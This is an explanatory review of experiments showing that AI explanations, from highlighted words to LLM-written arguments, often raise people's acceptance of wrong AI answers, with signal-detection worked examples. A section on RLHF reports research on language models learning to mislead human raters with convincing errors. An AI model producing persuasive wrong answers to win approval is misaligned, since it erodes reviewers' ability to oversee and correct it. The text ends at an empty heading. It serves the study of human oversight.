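# Evidence that persuasive AI explanations lower human detection of wrong answers

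## How acceptance of wrong answers is measured

AI systems that advise people often give reasons with their answers. A program that sorts product reviews into positive and negative can highlight the words that most influenced its decision. A program that reads medical images can lay a heat map over the region behind its diagnosis, and a chatbot can write out an argument. Researchers call all of these explanations. The term covers anything that accompanies an AI answer to explain why the system gave it, whether or not it describes what the system actually computed.

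AI systems make mistakes, so people often have to decide whether to act on what they produce. Explanations are meant to help by giving people something to inspect. If an explanation highlights words that have nothing to do with the verdict, or skips a step in its argument, the reader has grounds to reject the answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) sets out this hope and tests it with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were favourable, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test, most of them with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. With that help they did better than either people or the AI did alone, a result known as complementary performance. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

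Explanations meant to help people catch the AI's errors led them to accept more wrong answers, at least on the beer reviews and the admission test. On the book reviews, highlighting the words behind the AI's answer helped people catch somewhat more of its mistakes.

### The standard experiment

An experiment on this effect needs a task with known answers, so researchers can mark each decision right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues kept only reviews whose tone earlier readers had found unambiguous. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Three automotive experts decided the correct answer for each listing without seeing the AI's advice.

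The AI must also be wrong some of the time, and researchers usually set the error rate themselves by choosing which cases to show. Mishra and colleagues picked three cases that the AI had judged correctly for every one it had got wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used equal numbers of right and wrong answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots.)

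When the AI is far more accurate than the person, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even an uninformative explanation. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies that had credited explanations with improving decisions, and found that in each one the AI alone would have done better than people using its explanations. In their own study, they therefore matched the AI's accuracy to that of unaided people.

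Researchers then randomly assign participants to one of three groups. One group works without AI. A second, the prediction-only group, sees the AI's answer, sometimes with its confidence, but no explanation. The third sees the answer and an explanation. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill and caution, so if the second and third groups reliably differ, researchers can attribute the difference to the explanation. The no-AI group shows how well people do unaided, which researchers need to know to tell whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

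Mishra and colleagues left out the no-AI group, as did Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. The Bansal and Marusich teams told participants after every decision whether they had got it right, which gives people a chance to learn how far to trust the AI. Mishra's team gave no such feedback.

### The measures

The most direct measure is the wrong-answer acceptance rate, the share of wrong AI answers that a person accepts as right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) call it the human false positive rate in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Following wrong AI advice is called over-reliance, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) pairs it with under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice.

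A reviewer who rejects every answer accepts no wrong ones, so the wrong-answer acceptance rate alone can make a useless reviewer look good. Researchers therefore also need the acceptance rate for right answers and a way to combine the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory to do this. In this theory, each AI answer seems more or less sound to the reviewer, who accepts it if it seems sound enough to pass a certain threshold. Right answers tend to seem sounder than wrong ones, but some wrong answers seem sounder than some right ones.

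Two numbers then describe the reviewer. Let H be the share of right answers that the reviewer accepts and F the share of wrong answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use these formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. d' (read "d prime") measures discrimination, the ability to tell right AI answers from wrong ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes d' as the distance between the two ranges of evidence in units of their spread, with a d' of 0 meaning that a person cannot tell the two apart at all. c locates the threshold and measures acceptance bias, a person's general readiness to accept AI answers whether right or wrong. A negative c means the person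 leans towards accepting answers, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting them.

Langer and colleagues instead frame the task as detecting errors, so rejecting a wrong answer counts as a success. This reversal does not change d' but flips the sign of c, so it is worth checking which definition each paper uses before comparing their figures.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 70 of them right and 30 wrong, and a reviewer must accept or reject each one. Without explanations, the reviewer accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The reviewer therefore makes 74 correct decisions (56 right answers accepted and 18 wrong answers rejected) and accepts 12 wrong answers. With explanations, the reviewer accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, which gives 75 correct decisions but 18 wrong answers accepted.

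For contrast, the table also includes a hypothetical reviewer. Explanations raise this reviewer's acceptance of wrong answers to 60% and leave acceptance of right answers at 80%.

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Contrast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 74 | 75 | 68 |
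| Errors missed | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.59 |
| Acceptance bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.77 | −0.55 |

Missed errors rose by half with the explanations, but accuracy alone would not show this because it rose slightly, from 74% to 75%. People made 7 more correct decisions on the 70 right answers (a gain of 10 points) and 6 fewer on the 30 wrong ones (a loss of 20 points). The change in accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right 90 times in 100, the same change in behaviour would raise accuracy from 78% to 85%, but if it were right only half the time, accuracy would fall from 70% to 65%.

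Discrimination barely changes in this example. The reviewer accepted 60% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, and d' would have stayed at 1.09 if they had accepted 91% of right answers. Almost all of the rise in missed errors therefore comes from acceptance bias.

Mishra and colleagues found a milder pattern of this kind among their car buyers. Accuracy was 61.8% when people saw only the AI's overall verdict and 63.9% when they also saw an explanation. With explanations, acceptance rose from about 68% to 72% for right verdicts and from about 56% to 60% for wrong ones. Those rates give a d' of roughly 0.3 in both groups, which means people were poor at telling right verdicts from wrong ones with or without explanations. The rise for wrong verdicts could easily be due to chance. Each group had 60 people who saw four wrong verdicts each, so sampling error alone gives the difference between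 groups a margin of about nine points either way. Experiments of this type often measure acceptance of wrong answers least precisely, because wrong answers are the minority of the cases.

In the contrast case, the reviewer accepts more wrong answers but no more correct ones. Accuracy drops to 68%, and d' falls by almost half, which means the reviewer has become worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones. The value of c also changes because the reviewer accepts more answers overall.

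Explanations can also raise acceptance of right answers and lower acceptance of wrong ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports this result on law school admission questions. People who saw only the AI's prediction agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and recovered from 27.5% of its wrong ones. With explanations from a language model, the figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%.

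### Why the distinction matters for remedies

The reviewer who moves to 90% and 60% has lowered the bar for accepting answers, and the remedy is to raise it again. An employer might remind the reviewer how often the AI errs, attach a larger penalty to missed errors, or withdraw the explanations. Going back to the old rates catches 6 more errors but rejects 7 more right answers, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a rejected right answer. The ratio is surely far higher for a missed tumour, but it may not be for a used car. A low bar can be sensible policy, because in the model of Berger and colleagues, readiness to accept improves the joint result when the AI is more accurate than the person and worsens it when the person is more accurate.

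A stricter standard for accepting answers helps much less when the reviewer accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. With a d' of 0.59, that reviewer could get acceptance of wrong answers back down to 40% only by accepting 63% of right answers, down from 80%. More caution does not restore the lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The reviewer needs better evidence about the case, such as a source to consult or a test to run, or better conditions for using the evidence already there. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists poorly designed interfaces, too little viewing time, and deficits in attention, motivation and training among the things that keep overseers from noticing the cues they need.

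*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction in terms of payoffs. It compares people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task, and splits their shortfall into a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and a loss from failing to distinguish cases where they should follow it from cases where they shouldn't. Designers can use this split to decide which of the two problems is worth spending money on.

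### Rates that sound alike

Papers on the subject use several measures with similar names, and the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Palod and colleagues report both misjudgment, the share of wrong answers that people accept, and false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Misjudgment was 54.2% among people who saw only the AI's solution and 58.0% among those who also read an argument in favour of it, which makes the argument look harmful. But false trust was lower with the argument, at 43.9% compared with 47.3%, because the argument raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, a much larger increase than for wrong answers.

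Palod and colleagues conclude that such arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures fit that conclusion badly. Calculated from those figures, d', which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, is about 0.16 without the argument and 0.44 with it. But each group had 25 people, too few to firmly establish either the harm or the benefit.

Some researchers count a decision as over-reliance only if the person first gives a correct answer, then sees wrong advice and switches. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this definition, which excludes people who would have made the same mistake unaided. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions and looked only at cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct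 answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong. By this measure, people are reluctant to change their answers, with a c well above zero. A reviewer can look credulous across all cases but reluctant to switch in disagreements, because many acceptances are cases where the person already agreed with the AI.

Researchers have not agreed on when acceptance becomes excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several tests in use. One is whether people accept the AI's suggestions more often than the AI is right. By this test, the reviewer in the worked example accepts too many answers with explanations (81, when the AI is right 70 times) but not without them (68). Another test is whether people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones, which the reviewer does not do in either case.

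Signal detection theory can also be applied to people's judgments about the task itself, rather than about the advice. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, so a hit meant finding a theme that was there. Accuracy and d' did not differ detectably between people with no AI, people with a recommendation and people with a recommendation plus explanatory information. But compared with the no-AI group, the threshold for saying yes was 0.19 lower with a recommendation and 0.34 lower with a recommendation plus explanatory information. This is good evidence that advice can lower people's threshold for saying yes without changing their accuracy, but it does not measure how many wrong AI answers they accepted.

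### Human approval in training

These measurements matter for how developers build language models as well as for how people use them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the original model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. Developers use a reward model because paying people to score every output during training would cost too much. Wen and colleagues point out that what looks correct to people can differ from what is correct. When a rater approves a wrong answer, the reward model learns from that mistake, so training can end up rewarding convincing errors.

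Many hopes for human control of capable AI rest on the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing it. A completed sudoku, for example, takes a minute to verify and much longer to solve. If most work were like that, people could supervise systems that outperform them, but how far the claim extends is disputed. A sudoku grid contains everything needed to check it, whereas checking a price estimate or a diagnosis requires going back to the evidence and using much the same judgment that produced the answer. Participants in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues had each car's photographs, specifications and asking price, and they still accepted more than half of the AI's wrong verdicts.

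## Experiments with explanations from conventional classifiers

People were accepting wrong answers that came with explanations well before chatbots wrote the explanations. Most of the early experiments used classifiers, programs that sort each case into one of a few categories. A classifier produces a label and usually a confidence score, but no reasons. Researchers therefore used a second program to estimate which parts of the input had most influenced the label, and highlighted those parts for the reader.

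### The experiment with matched accuracy

Bansal and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration because they removed the AI's usual advantage in accuracy over the people it advised. They picked 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews on which their classifier was 84% accurate. In pilot tests, people working alone had scored 87% on the beer reviews and 85% on the book ones. For a harder task, they used 20 questions from a Law School Admission Test (LSAT) preparation book, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%.

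About 100 people took part in each condition. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. The simplest explanation highlighted only the words in a review that favoured the AI's top answer. Another also highlighted, in a second colour, the words that favoured the alternative. An adaptive version explained the alternative only when the AI's confidence fell below a cut-off, about 89% on the reviews. This was meant to make people think harder about the answers most likely to be wrong. On the reviews, participants earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying the AI.

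The team found no program that could explain answers to LSAT questions, so one of the researchers wrote the explanations. For correct options, the researcher condensed the preparation book's explanation to at most two sentences. The book did not argue for the wrong options, so the researcher wrote an argument for each in the same tone and at similar length. Whenever the AI chose wrongly, participants read one of these arguments, written by a person to sound like the explanations for correct answers. In this respect the LSAT task is more like later experiments with language models than like experiments that used highlighted words as explanations.

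In the main experiment, people scored 82% on the beer reviews by themselves and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. When top-answer explanations were added, they scored 88%, a difference well within chance. Explanations brought no significant gain on the book reviews or the LSAT either, and highlights picked by a researcher did no better than automatic ones.

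Average accuracy stayed flat, but on the beer reviews and the LSAT, top-answer explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the pilot study, also arguing for the alternative answer weakened this effect, presumably because it reminded people that the other answer had some support. The adaptive version lowered agreement with the AI's less confident answers but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews below the confidence cut-off in each set, so people who were generally wary of those answers were bound to reject some correct ones too.

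The book reviews showed the opposite effect. When the AI was wrong, people who saw top-answer explanations were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on this set were easy to spot, since most people working alone got the reviews it misjudged right. Participants may have learned from these mistakes to discount the AI. Consistent with this, 30% said they had mostly ignored it, compared with 23% on the beer reviews and 11% on the LSAT.

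The AI's blunders alone cannot explain why the group with highlights did better, because the people who saw only the AI's confidence watched the same blunders. The paper is also not quite consistent on this point, since its discussion says the AI's errors overlapped with people's errors more on book reviews than on the other tasks. The highlights may have shown readers what kind of mistake the AI was making, which the feedback after each item then confirmed. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) similarly argues that people can use explanations as extra cues to learn when to rely on an AI.

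To learn in this way, a reader needs some independent sense of the right answer. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) reports an experiment in which one group did an anonymised version of a task, so it had no strong intuitions about the task. That group agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for people who did the ordinary version.

### Why earlier studies looked favourable

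In all eight of the earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues tabulated, the AI outperformed the people it was advising. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51% alone and 75% with an AI that gave explanations, while the AI alone scored 87%.

A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a person and an AI each choose between two answers, and they disagree. Exactly one of them is right. If the AI is right with probability p and the person with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the AI is the one who is right is

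p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

With the hotel-review figures, p is 0.87 and q is 0.51, and the AI is right in about 86% of disagreements, so people gain by deferring to it, whatever persuades them to do so. When p and q are equal, the formula gives 50%, and deferring at random gains nothing. People then benefit only if they defer in the right cases, which explanations were supposed to help them do. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises the same doubt about the favourable studies, noting that the explanations may have convinced people to trust the AI blindly.

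### Ratings of trust and preference

Designers often judge explanations by asking users which ones they like, trust or find helpful. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared such ratings with users' performance. They showed 102 people photographs of 24 meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. Most participants received advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

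Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation. Others also saw explanations, half of them inductive and half deductive. Inductive explanations showed four photographs of meals that the AI had classed as similar, and left people to draw their own conclusion. Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Either kind could expose a mistake. The photographs beside a plate of churros with chocolate might show sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the list for a plate of apples and beets might include avocados and bacon.

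People who saw explanations of either kind trusted the AI more than people who saw none. They trusted the ingredient lists more than the photographs and found them more helpful, and 63% preferred the AI that gave lists. The two kinds worked about equally well when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with the photographs but only 48% with the lists, even though they liked the lists better. A repeat of the experiment gave the same main results.

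The experiment is less informative about whether explanations do harm compared with a recommendation alone. Overall accuracy was 74% with explanations and 68% without, but the AI far outperformed unaided people, who scored 46%, so agreeing with it more often would tend to raise accuracy. The paper separates results for right and wrong recommendations only for the two kinds of explanation, and only 19 people saw recommendations without an explanation.

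Buçinca and colleagues also tested a common shortcut, in which participants predict what the AI will decide instead of making the decision themselves. The 183 people who did this performed equally well with either kind of explanation and preferred the photographs. A designer relying on this test would have picked the photographs, which were the more useful explanation, but on the basis of a preference that disappeared when people made real decisions.

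Participants' ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants called the AI's help useful when it came with hand-picked adaptive explanations, compared with 57% when they saw only its confidence. On the LSAT questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions on either task.

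### Explanations and biased advice

Regulators and companies often recommend explanations as a safeguard against discrimination, on the theory that a person who sees a bad reason will reject the AI's advice. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 600 people, who read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The AI got six of the 14 wrong, always in line with gender stereotypes. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

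The researchers built two classifiers that gave identical recommendations on these biographies but based them on different words. One used words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used words that predict a person's sex, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife". One group saw the first classifier's words highlighted, another saw the second's, and a third saw no highlights. Everyone got the same recommendations, so any difference in behaviour between the groups had to come from the highlights.

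Participants judged the AI less fair when it highlighted gendered words. They also overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often than when it highlighted job-related words, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga. But they were no better at choosing which recommendations to override. They moved more women into the professor category whether or not they were professors. With job-related highlights, participants accepted more stereotyped labels, whether or not the labels were correct. Accuracy was about the same in all three groups.

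The gap in error rates between men and women narrowed with gendered highlights and widened with job-related ones. Gendered highlights changed which people the errors fell on but did not help participants catch biased errors, as an auditor looking only at that gap might conclude. The experiment also shows that explanations can raise or lower acceptance, depending on whether the reasons look respectable, without necessarily making people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Mishra and colleagues later found the same lack of improvement among car buyers across four ways of presenting the AI's advice.

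### What the meta-analyses found

Reviewers have since pooled these experiments, usually reporting effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely participants' scores are spread. On the beer reviews, the standard deviation was 5 or 6 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would be about half a percentage point of accuracy.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found nine articles with usable data. People who saw an AI's answers with explanations did 0.59 standard deviations better than people with no AI, but only 0.07 better than people who saw the answers alone (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). The second comparison uses 999 observations. It excludes the experiment by Bansal and colleagues because Schemmer's team counted confidence scores as explanations,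 which left that experiment with no group that received unexplained advice.

The individual results behind the 0.07 varied widely. The most negative result came from *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), which tested decision rules as explanations for predictions about people's income and whether defendants would reoffend. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that a new experiment could plausibly produce a result anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74.

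*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a newer and larger analysis of explainable AI (XAI), found a smaller average benefit. It covered 27 articles and counted an answer with a confidence score as unexplained advice, which is the more natural reading. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved task performance by 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. Even this small benefit may be inflated, because it was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias but 0.05 in those with the soundest methods, where it could have been chance. Highlighted features, similar examples and "what would have changed the answer" explanations did not differ reliably in their effects.

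In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to study when people and AI together do better than either alone. People with AI help outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of the better of the person or the AI alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either result. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, since it compares experiments that also differed in many other ways.

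The relative skill of people and the AI mattered far more. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, while together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The researchers hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong.

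The same three researchers found a more favourable sign for explanations in research on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find 420 papers and pool their results. The gain over unaided people was larger in experiments where the AI explained itself. They describe this comparison as exploratory. Its baseline is also unaided people, so it cannot separate the benefit of an explanation from the benefit of the answer that came with it.

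All four meta-analyses pool overall performance, and none reports how often people accepted wrong answers. An average effect near zero could mean that explanations did nothing, or that they helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, as Bansal and colleagues observed. The meta-analyses therefore give good reason to doubt that explanations usually make people much more accurate, but they do not show how much explanations increase over-reliance.

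An average can also hide settings where explanations work well. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports experiments in which domain experts did real tasks from their own work, with or without heat maps showing what the AI's prediction was based on. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with the heat maps. These experts could immediately inspect the places the heat maps highlighted and knew how to judge what they saw, whereas many of the pooled studies recruited online workers with no special knowledge.

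### Why explanations add acceptance

One proposed cause is the effort of weighing an explanation, since people avoid mental work when they can. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that their participants found the ingredient lists tiring to evaluate and went along with the AI instead. When they asked 11 people to think aloud while making the same decisions, eight preferred the photographs, the reverse of the main experiment, perhaps because talking through each decision forced them to engage with the explanations. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats this engagement as a strategic choice that people make differently when the task changes.

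Participants' accounts in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues support the same conclusion. Of the people shown explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 9% used the highlights to read faster, but a reader who stops at a highlighted positive opening can miss a negative ending.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a second account, in which people take explanations as a sign that an AI is generally capable and so follow it without vetting each recommendation. Researchers can test this with empty, or placebic, explanations, which look like reasons but convey nothing about how the AI reached its answer. If these also raise acceptance, the quality of the reasons cannot explain the increase.

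The results are suggestive but mixed. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Eiband and others in which empty explanations produced trust similar to that produced by real ones. Poyiadzi et al. (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, review several more experiments. In one, empty explanations strongly increased agreement with a classifier compared with no explanation. In another, they increased trust only when participants believed that a human had written them. An earlier study by Poyiadzi et al. found that people did better on chess tests after explanations they could act on than after empty ones, so content matters for learning even if it matters less for trust.

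Tests with empty explanations do not cleanly show whether people defer to an AI because it seems competent or because they want to save effort. Someone who wants to stop thinking may accept an empty reason as readily as a good one. Several of these studies also measured trust, but people can report more trust without following wrong advice more often.

Anchoring is a third possible cause. People rely heavily on the first information they receive, and in most of these experiments the AI's answer appeared before they had formed a view. But people who see the answer without an explanation are exposed to the same anchor, so anchoring can account for the added acceptance only if an explanation strengthens it, for instance by drawing attention to words that support the answer. Bansal and colleagues displayed the LSAT advice in a separate panel, and more participants in that task worked out their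 own answer before consulting the AI. Explanations still lowered accuracy on the AI's wrong answers, which suggests that anchoring was not the only cause, although the tasks differed in too many ways to be sure.

Buçinca and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made the best decisions when they gave a preliminary answer before seeing the AI's. Anchoring predicts this result. The effort account also predicts it, because committing to an answer makes people think about the case.

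None of the three accounts gives much weight to what an explanation says, and there is evidence that its content matters. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people agreed less with the AI's low-confidence answers when it explained both possible answers than when it explained only its own. If the mere presence of reasons signalled competence, explaining both should have won at least as much agreement. In Schoeffer's experiment, the highlights were equally prominent in both groups, but participants overrode the AI more when the highlighted words concerned gender. *The Drawback of Insight* (2024), a study of how personality affects agreement with an image classifier, also reports that detailed explanations can reduce agreement. People evidently read explanations, at least in part, and an explanation that argues for only one answer gives them more reasons to accept that answer than to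 doubt it.

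## Experiments with explanations written by language models

A language model can write a plausible paragraph supporting almost any answer, including a wrong one. A written explanation states what the evidence means, whereas readers shown only highlighted words must work that out themselves. The explanation often sounds equally confident whether the answer is right or wrong.

In some experiments, the language model answered the questions itself, and the researchers studied the cases it got wrong. In others, the researchers told the model which answer to defend. The mistakes in the first kind of experiment are closer to those people encounter in everyday use. The second kind shows how convincingly a model can argue for a wrong answer, but not how often it would do so without being told to.

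### When the model makes its own mistakes

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on mistakes that the ChatGPT of the time made on its own. Each of 80 online workers judged whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims were hard because their writers had drawn them from Wikipedia to fool people. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved for each claim by a search program, and another saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on the same paragraphs.

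People who read ChatGPT's explanations judged 74% of claims correctly, compared with 73% for people who read the paragraphs and 59% for people with no help. They took about one minute per claim, while people who read the paragraphs took two and a half. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, and people who read its explanations judged 87% of those correctly. When ChatGPT was wrong, they judged 35% correctly, compared with 49% for people with no help and 54% for people who read the paragraphs. People who read the explanations spent about as long on wrong ones as on right ones. When asked how they had decided, they often said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, even if the quotation or the reasoning was faulty.

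Each group had only 16 people, and each person saw four or five wrong verdicts. Si and colleagues report the drop below unaided accuracy as statistically significant, but the spread of scores implies a margin of error of about 17 points either way, which is larger than the 14-point drop. The 19-point gap between people who read explanations and people who read paragraphs is only slightly larger than that margin. The experiment also had no group that saw the verdict without an explanation, so the verdict itself may have caused some of the harm.

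Because each claim had two possible answers, these scores also give acceptance rates. People with explanations accepted 87% of ChatGPT's right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, a d' of 0.74. People with the paragraphs never saw the verdicts, but their answers matched 79% of the right ones and 46% of the wrong ones, a d' of 0.91. Unaided people's answers matched 61% and 51%, a d' of 0.25. People with explanations were therefore better than unaided people at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, but also much more likely to agree with both kinds.

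Si and colleagues then tried to reduce over-reliance by having ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim and showing people the two arguments side by side. Over-reliance fell, but people were no more accurate than with the paragraphs alone. Combining the original explanation with the paragraphs didn't make them more accurate either. The contrasting version also left out ChatGPT's verdict, and having no recommendation to follow may have reduced over-reliance as much as the opposing argument did. Some of the opposing arguments were poor. To argue against the true claim that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune, ChatGPT cited proposals for future missions as evidence that more than one had already been there.

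Palod and colleagues ran a cleaner test by keeping the AI's answer on screen while showing people arguments for and against it. The answers, including the wrong ones, were generated by DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its working before it answers. People who saw only the solution accepted about 60% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. With two-sided arguments, they accepted about 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones. Another group read R1's raw working, called a reasoning trace, and accepted about 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones.

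People who read the two-sided arguments and people who read the traces were equally accurate, at 60.4%, and d' was about 0.55 in both groups. Palod and colleagues nevertheless conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw both sides were less ready than trace readers to accept either right or wrong answers, but the groups were small, so even that difference is uncertain. Participants rated the traces and summaries of them as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although the traces were the model's own working. Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and others in which explanations raised reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies lowered reliance on wrong ones.

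### More persuasive and longer explanations

If people accept an AI's answers because its explanations are persuasive, they should accept more answers when the explanations are more persuasive. Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the participants used census data to predict whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. GPT-4o's predictions were right about three-quarters of the time on income and two-thirds of the time on students. Some participants saw only its prediction, and the rest also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers specified the style but not the answer, so the errors were GPT-4o's own.

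Before collecting data, the team registered its predictions that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four groups (p = 0.44, meaning that chance alone would often produce differences this large). Reliance, the share of decisions that followed the AI, did differ (p = 0.03), but not in the expected order. Only the neutral explanations reliably raised it above the level for people who saw the AI's prediction alone. The mildly persuasive explanations came close to a reliable increase. Reliance fell back with the extremely persuasive explanations, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put readers off.

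Marusich and colleagues then compared how often people relied on right and wrong predictions, an exploratory analysis that they had not registered. People who saw only the prediction followed GPT-4o more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and in some groups the gap appeared to shrink. A smaller gap would suggest that explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but the team reported no significance test for it.

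The flat accuracy also does not show whether people caught fewer wrong answers, because accepting more right answers can offset accepting more wrong ones. Two other exploratory results count against persuasive wording. People took longer to decide after extremely persuasive explanations, and about 23% of people outperformed the AI with either persuasive style, compared with about 30% with neutral explanations or none, although this second difference could be due to chance.

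The length of an explanation has a clearer effect, at least on people's confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which reports that these experiments had 301 participants, adds that the longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper suggests that readers can mistake reading a fluent explanation for understanding the subject.

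Wording can also help people judge answers. When Steyvers and colleagues adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,730 judgments on forecasts of one household's weekly electricity use. Language models made all of these judgments, so the results are not evidence about people. The judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the explanations. On four of the five tasks, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. In one of these tasks, the judges' average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with one, and 3.90 with an explanation written for a different week. The increase from 3.81 to 3.90 just missed significance.

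On the fifth task, the judges had to say which forecasts were reliable. Lukassen and colleagues had corrupted the input data for some weeks, which made the resulting forecasts misleading. Without explanations, the judges accepted 95% of sound forecasts and 70% of misleading ones. With explanations, they accepted 98% and 85%, so they caught half as many misleading forecasts, but d' hardly changed, from 1.12 to 1.08. The judges had mostly become more willing to call any forecast reliable. This is a reason for caution when using language models to review AI output, but people may respond differently.

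### Arguments for an assigned answer

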